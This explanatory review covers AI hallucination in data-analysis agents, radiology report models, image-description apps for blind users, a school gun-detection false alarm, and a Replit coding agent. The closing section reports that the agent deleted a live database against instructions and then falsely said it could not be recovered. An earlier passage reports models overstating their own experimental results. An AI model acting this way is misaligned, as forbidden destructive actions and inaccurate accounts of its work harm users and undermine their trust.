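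People also mix outside knowledge into their analyses. *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis* (Dutta, Gupta et al., 2025) describes ConDABench, a benchmark built from 338 articles about public datasets. One model extracted 2,398 question-answer pairs from the articles, and another tried to write code that would reproduce each answer from the data. It succeeded for 1,420 pairs (59%). In most of the other cases, either the article's claim did not follow from the data or the files had been updated after the article appeared. Training on such articles exposes a model to many unsupported claims presented as findings.

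Requiring working code for every claim is a good way to catch invented findings, but chance findings can still get through. In one of the paper's examples, an article gives a correlation of −0.1259 between the budgets and ratings of low-budget horror films without defining "low-budget". The model tries different limits until the code produces that number. If the article's author had also chosen the limit to get a striking result, the code would reproduce the p-hacking. Experts who checked 275 of the finished problems found that 93% needed no correction, but they checked only whether the answers were right for these files, not whether the patterns would hold in new data.

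An agent can also overstate results when it summarises its own experiments. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training AI models. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement of a recent human method, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. They had real experimental results available, so better tools or more data would not have prevented the error.

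### Causes read into correlations

Suppose sick days depend only on age, and younger employees take 4 a year on average while older ones take 10. The older employees also tend to live further away:

| | Younger employees | Older employees | Average sick days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short commute | 40 | 10 | 5.2 |
| Long commute | 10 | 40 | 8.8 |

People with long commutes take 3.6 more sick days, and the same difference would appear in a new sample of employees. But people of the same age take the same number of sick days whether their commutes are long or short, so the commute has no effect. An agent that recommends moving the office closer to employees' homes would be giving bad advice based on a real pattern.

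In this example, comparing people of the same age would reveal the mistake. In other cases the important factor may be missing from the file, and then no calculation on the data can settle the question. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that this is a basic limitation of data-analysis agents. A programming agent can run its program to see if it works, but an agent that analyses biological data usually can't carry out the experiment that would test its explanation. The paper warns that agents may therefore produce publishable claims faster than scientists can check them.

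This is an argument rather than a measurement, and there is much less evidence about agents assuming causes than about agents reporting findings in noise. Null datasets can't provide that evidence because they contain no real correlations to misinterpret. A suitable test would plant a correlation that comes entirely from a third factor, leave that factor out of the file, and count how often the agent's report uses causal words such as "because" or "leads to".

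### What each check can catch

Users can check an agent's report in several ways, and each way catches different failures.

| Check | Invented result | Finding in noise | Assumed cause | Outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code | Wrong numbers only | No | No | No |
| Trace each claim to an output | Yes | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Correct for all comparisons | No | Yes, if the record is complete | No | No |
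| Test on held-out data | Sometimes | Usually | No | No |

Rerunning the code catches numbers that the program doesn't produce, but it can't catch a claim that no code supports, because the program runs the same with or without that claim. Rerunning the whole agent is a weaker check than it seems, because a misleading pattern in the file is still there the next time and the agent may well find it again. When Liu ran each commercial agent three times on the same null data, all three runs agreed in 70–85% of cases.

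Tracing starts from the report instead of the code, and the checker looks for the output that supports each claim. This exposes the regression that the agent never ran and the winter peak in sick days, because no output supports either. Tracing can also expose an assumed cause, if the checker notices that the only output behind "long commutes make people ill" is a correlation. It can't catch a finding that is only noise, because the correlation of 0.25 does appear in the output.

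Tracing a hallucination to its source is hard to automate when an agent has taken many steps. For the benchmark *AgentHallu* (2026), people marked the step at which each hallucination entered in 693 records of agents' work. The best of 13 models found that step in 41.1% of cases, and in only 11.6% when the error involved tool use. For now, a model judge is therefore a poor substitute for reading the outputs.

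Users also cannot rely on an agent to flag doubtful analyses. Rewolinski and colleagues had a second agent read each analysis and estimate how often repeating it would give a more positive answer. The estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with what actually happened on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data, where a warning would have been most useful.

The most direct check on findings in noise is to set some rows aside, let the agent search the rest, and then test its findings on the held-out rows. Of the 9.5 false correlations expected among the 20 unrelated columns, each has a 2.5% chance of being significant again in the same direction, so about 0.24 would survive on average. Liu tried something similar by applying a fixed test to the agents' forecasts for 360 later months. Success on the null samples fell to 5% or less, but the test confirmed only 25–28% of the samples with a real signal.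 Setting data aside leaves less for both the search and the test, so weak effects are easy to miss.

The final claim must also rest only on the held-out rows. *p-hacking-skills* simulates researchers who run a second study only if the first looks promising, when there is no real effect. If they report the second study alone, they get a false positive 5.0% of the time, which is the intended rate. The rate rises to 17% if they combine both studies, and to 58% if they report whichever looks better.

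The rows must also be new. In an earlier version of Liu's simulation, the same sequences of returns occurred in both periods, and some agents built models that exploited the repetition and passed the test. With public data, a language model may have seen the later months in training. Liu found that Opus could recall some historical returns without any tools.

When data arrive over time, a user can avoid setting any aside. He et al. propose dividing an experiment into batches and fixing the analysis of each batch before the agent sees that batch's outcomes. The agent can then use those outcomes only to improve its analysis of later batches. In their experiments where there was no effect to find, this reduced the false positive rate from 11.1% to 6.8%, about the same as with no search, and every observation still counted towards the result.

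Testing an assumed cause on held-out data does not show whether it is real, because older employees live further away in those rows too. To find out whether commuting makes people ill, the company would have to change who commutes, for example by letting a randomly chosen half of the staff work from home and comparing the two groups' sick days a year later.

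## Documented failures in medicine, accessibility, security and business

Cases from everyday use illustrate the harm an unsupported claim can cause and how people notice it. We can't use them to estimate how often such claims occur, because people report only the errors they catch and journalists pick the most striking of those. In medicine and accessibility, some researchers have measured error rates by checking every output for a group of patients or users, but these rates apply only to the models and people they studied.

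### A brain structure that does not exist

In 2024, Google published a paper introducing Med-Gemini, a group of AI models for medical images and records. The paper included examples of abnormalities that the AI had found and radiologists had missed. One was an "old left basilar ganglia infarct" on a CT scan of the head. An infarct is tissue that has died for lack of blood. The brain has basal ganglia, which help control movement, and a basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem, but it has no basilar ganglia.

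More than 50 people wrote the paper and medical professionals reviewed it, but none of them corrected "basilar" to "basal", according to The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025). Bryan Moore, a neurologist, noticed the error and told Google. The company corrected its blog post about the paper without announcing the change, and staff told Moore it was a typo. After Moore criticised this publicly, Google restored "basilar" and added a caption saying that the word was a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model had learned from its training data, and that the meaning of the report was unchanged. The paper still contained the error when The Verge published its article in August 2025.

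Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer of the hospital group Providence, said the mistake was "two letters, but it's a big deal". Doctors usually treat a problem in the basal ganglia very differently from one in the basilar artery. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, thought the mistake was much more likely to be a hallucination than a typo.

If the scan does show an old infarct in the left basal ganglia, as Google maintains, the model found something real and gave it the wrong name. That is closer to misperception than invention, and a neurologist would probably guess what the report meant. But "typo" is a poor description of the error, because according to Google the model learned the wrong word from its training data, and it may well use it again.

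Shah also worries about errors that spread through medical records. In one case at Providence, somebody had entered a positive cancer result as negative, and an AI tool that read the notes kept repeating the error. The tool was not hallucinating, because the notes supported its claim. An invented finding could spread the same way. Once it is in a patient's record, it becomes input for the next system, and comparing that system's output with its input will no longer reveal the error.

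The wording of a question can also matter. Judy Gichoya, a radiology researcher at Emory University, gave Google's later model MedGemma an X-ray of a patient with a rib problem. When her question included the patient's age and sex, the model diagnosed the problem correctly. When she asked only what it saw in the X-ray, it reported a normal adult chest. This error was falsely reassuring, whereas Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses of missing scans leaned towards serious disease. The omission became a hallucination because calling the chest normal implies that nothing is wrong anywhere in the picture.

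### Invented content in X-ray reports

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, measured how often AI-generated chest X-ray reports contain errors. They used X-rays from 478 adults who came to a Korean emergency department with fever or respiratory symptoms and had a CT scan the same day. Five medical models each wrote a report from the X-ray alone, without the patient's history or earlier scans. Three chest radiologists rated these reports and the hospital's original ones without knowing who or what had written each.

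The raters counted a hallucination if a report contained something that a single frontal X-ray can't show, such as a comparison with an earlier scan, the patient's history or an exact measurement. One report by the model MedVersa mentioned communication with a physician.

False findings did not count as hallucinations. The researchers measured them by using a program to extract the findings from each report, then comparing those findings with the CT scan. The last two columns of the table are derived from their results and show, among patients without a condition, the share whose report said they had it. Lung opacity is a cloudy area, often a sign of pneumonia, and pleural effusion is fluid around the lungs.

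| Report written by | Median length in words | Ratings that found a hallucination | False lung opacity | False pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 5 | 0.1% | 15% | 3% |
| AIRead | 10 | 0.3% | 29% | 8% |
| MedGemma | 275 | 5.4% | 52% | 25% |
| Lingshu | 32 | 11.0% | 11% | 10% |
| MedVersa | 46 | 12.3% | 13% | 3% |
| MAIRA-2 | 19 | 17.4% | 17% | 9% |

A model with a low hallucination rate in this study may still often report things that aren't there. AIRead almost never mentioned an imaginary earlier scan, but it reported lung opacity in 29% of the patients whose CT showed none, about twice the radiologists' rate. MedVersa had the opposite pattern. Many of the false findings are probably misreadings of a real shadow, though the study doesn't separate these from findings with no basis in the image.

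AIRead also found more of the real opacities than the radiologists did (78% against 61%), so part of the difference may come from AIRead reporting doubtful findings more readily. The raters considered 84.5% of its reports usable with at most minor changes, compared with 74.3% of the radiologists' reports. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the radiologists, because residents wrote about three quarters of the hospital's reports and specialists wrote the rest during a doctors' strike that increased their workload. The study also lists Soombit.ai, the company that makes AIRead, among its author affiliations.

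Radiologists often compare a scan with earlier ones, so a model trained on their reports may learn to write "unchanged" even when it has no earlier scan to compare. This is a likelier explanation for the hallucinations than report length, because MAIRA-2's reports were short and had the highest hallucination rate.

General-purpose chatbots did far worse in *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, published in January 2026, which counted invented findings directly and found them in 74.4% of 2,520 assessments of X-rays, CT and MRI scans. The chatbots rarely mistook the type of scan or the part of the body (4.6%), so most of the invented findings were in scans they had identified correctly. The models included Gemini 2.0, which is now old, and current ones would probably do better.

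Telling the chatbots about the patient's clinical situation reduced the rate of invented findings from 81.4% to 67.4%. Clinical details can suggest the right finding, much as the wording of ReXVQA's questions helped a model that had no X-rays, so the chatbots didn't necessarily read the scans better.

### Descriptions for people who can't see the picture

Blind people who use AI to read a label or describe a room usually can't check the output by looking again, as a radiologist can with a scan. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app to use for two weeks in late 2024. Users took a photograph, received a one-sentence description from GPT-4o and could then ask questions about it. The researchers compared the output from 551 uses with the photographs.

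Of the initial descriptions, 91.8% contained no hallucination, but the model's answers to questions were much less reliable. Participants asked 549 questions that their photographs could answer. The model gave false information in response to 22.2% of them and declined to answer another 10.8%. Among the 468 questions it tried to answer, the share with false information was 26%, and for questions about text and graphics it was 46%. A short description can leave out the small print on a medicine bottle, but someone who asks for the dose needs it.

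Most of the examples are misreadings, such as a dose of 100 mg in place of 200 mg or a wrong cooking time. Some are inventions, as when a man asked how to change his printer's ink cartridge and the output described built-in braille markings that the printer did not have.

The 22.2% excludes another 77 questions that couldn't be answered from the photographs, for example because the image was blurred or didn't show the relevant part. Such questions give a model the most reason to guess, and the researchers noticed that GPT-4o answered confidently even when text was unreadable. The share of unsupported answers across all questions may therefore have been higher. However, the study used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and newer models read text and charts considerably better.

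Participants rated their trust in the output at 3.76 out of 5 on average. They gave one of the two lowest ratings in 26 of 446 completed diary entries, typically when they had acted on a wrong answer at once or asked a sighted person. One participant asked whether some cheese had blue mould and got the answer that none was visible, but a friend who was there could see it. Another received the wrong seat number on a plane, which caused confusion during boarding. The high trust ratings must partly reflect undiscovered errors. One participant gradually stopped checking the answers after a run of accurate ones.

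### Finding errors without sight

Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 blind and low-vision people about how they check AI image-description tools. Many first try them in places they already know. One person used an app in a familiar bar and noticed that it named brands the bar didn't sell. Others rely on touch or sound. An app described one item as possibly an ice pop, but its owner could feel it was a pack of corn on the cob. A school employee used an app to read the extension number on an office phone, then dialled the number to test it and reached the school counsellor instead.

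When users have no other way to check a description, they judge whether it makes sense. This can catch obvious errors, such as when one app described a participant's cat as a rattlesnake in the living room. It works much less well for the typical hallucination, because models tend to report absent objects that fit the scene. It can also lead users to doubt a correct description. One participant doubted an app that described a vending machine in a staff room because they had never come across one in such a room, but a colleague confirmed that it was there.

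Some people run the same picture through several apps and look for contradictions. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested a faster way to do this with 15 blind participants. Three models described each of nine difficult images three times. For each image, participants received a single description, a list of all nine descriptions, or a merged version with a summary of where the models agreed and disagreed. Participants had up to four minutes to point out claims that seemed unreliable.

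| Participants received | Claims flagged per image | False alarms | Perceived reliability (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 5 of 24 | 5.78 |
| A list of nine descriptions | 2.24 | 17 of 101 | 4.76 |
| A merged version and summary | 2.62 | 13 of 118 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged almost five times as many claims with the summary as with a single description, without a larger share of false alarms. But nine descriptions contain more errors than one, and Chen and colleagues don't report what share of the errors people missed, so the increase doesn't mean that participants became five times better at finding errors. The method also can't reveal a mistake that all the models make, and it casts doubt on true details that only one of them mentions.

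When given only one description, participants mostly objected to missing detail or tentative wording. One participant trusted a chart description because it contained no phrases such as "perhaps", although that description had some of the most serious factual errors in the set. This gives developers an incentive to make models hedge too little, since a model that hedges when it should may seem less reliable than one that is confidently wrong.

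How people respond to errors depends on the stakes. *More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026) reports interviews with 19 blind and low-vision users, who generally accepted AI for tasks such as drafting emails but preferred a person for financial, medical or navigation information. This is sensible, but users have to know in advance which tasks will turn out to be important. It also doesn't help much at work, where another person may not be available. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), some blind software professionals used AI for tasks they thought their sighted colleagues wouldn't give it, such as analysing log files. Checking the output took them longer than it took those colleagues, and some decided not to use AI at work.

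### A crisp bag and a gun

In October 2025, police handcuffed and searched a student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, and found only an empty crisp bag. An AI system that scans the schools' security footage for guns had flagged the bag as a possible firearm, according to *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, a CNN report by Tsui and Sottile. The student told The Banner, a Baltimore newspaper, that officers had pointed their guns at him and yelled for him to get on the ground.

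Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School* explains that school safety staff had by then reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal didn't know this and the police became involved. According to district records cited by Particle News, a news aggregator, the system raised the alert at 7:04 p.m. and staff cancelled it by 7:06, but the principal reported it at 7:17 and officers arrived at about 7:23.

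Omnilert, the company behind the system, expressed regret and blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way the student was holding it. If that is right, the error was a misperception, because the system described a real object, the bag in his hand, as a "possible firearm". The student said he put the bag in his pocket after finishing the crisps. If his hand was already empty when the system flagged him, the error was an invention. Outsiders can't tell which happened because, according to Particle News, Omnilert declined to release the image.

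The company and the school district also said that the system had worked as designed. They have a point, since the alert reported only a possible gun and the person who checked it cancelled it within about two minutes. But a design that relies on people to catch false alarms must also ensure that the correction reaches everyone who received the alarm. False alarms are bound to happen in a system this large. The district has more than 7,000 cameras, and if each produced just one false alarm every ten years, there would still be about two a day. That rate is hypothetical, because the real one can't be estimated from a single case.

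### A deleted database and a false report about it

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He had told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it deleted the live application's database. The deletion was a harmful action rather than a hallucination, but the agent then gave a false account of the consequences.

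The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, could not restore the database and that all earlier versions were gone. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and wrote, in posts that LatestLY reproduces, that it worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he suspected the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. The news reports don't contain enough detail to classify the error. If the agent presented the answer as the result of a check that it had never run, the answer was a hallucination of the same kind as invented tool output. If the agent was repeating incorrect general information about Replit's product, the answer was an ordinary factual mistake.

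OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, states that the agent also fabricated data to cover up the error. The entry is weak evidence for this because it labels the summary containing the claim as AI-generated and refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered the data.

The agent's explanation is not much better evidence. According to SFist (2025), it wrote that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment". A model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation, whether or not it reflects the actual cause. Records of the agent's commands and their results would be more informative. The message that Claude Fable 5.1 invented and attributed to a user is better documented in this respect, because Anthropic was monitoring the session.

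Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes make another deletion less likely and recovery easier, but an agent could still wrongly report that recovery is impossible, and the user would have to try the rollback to find out.
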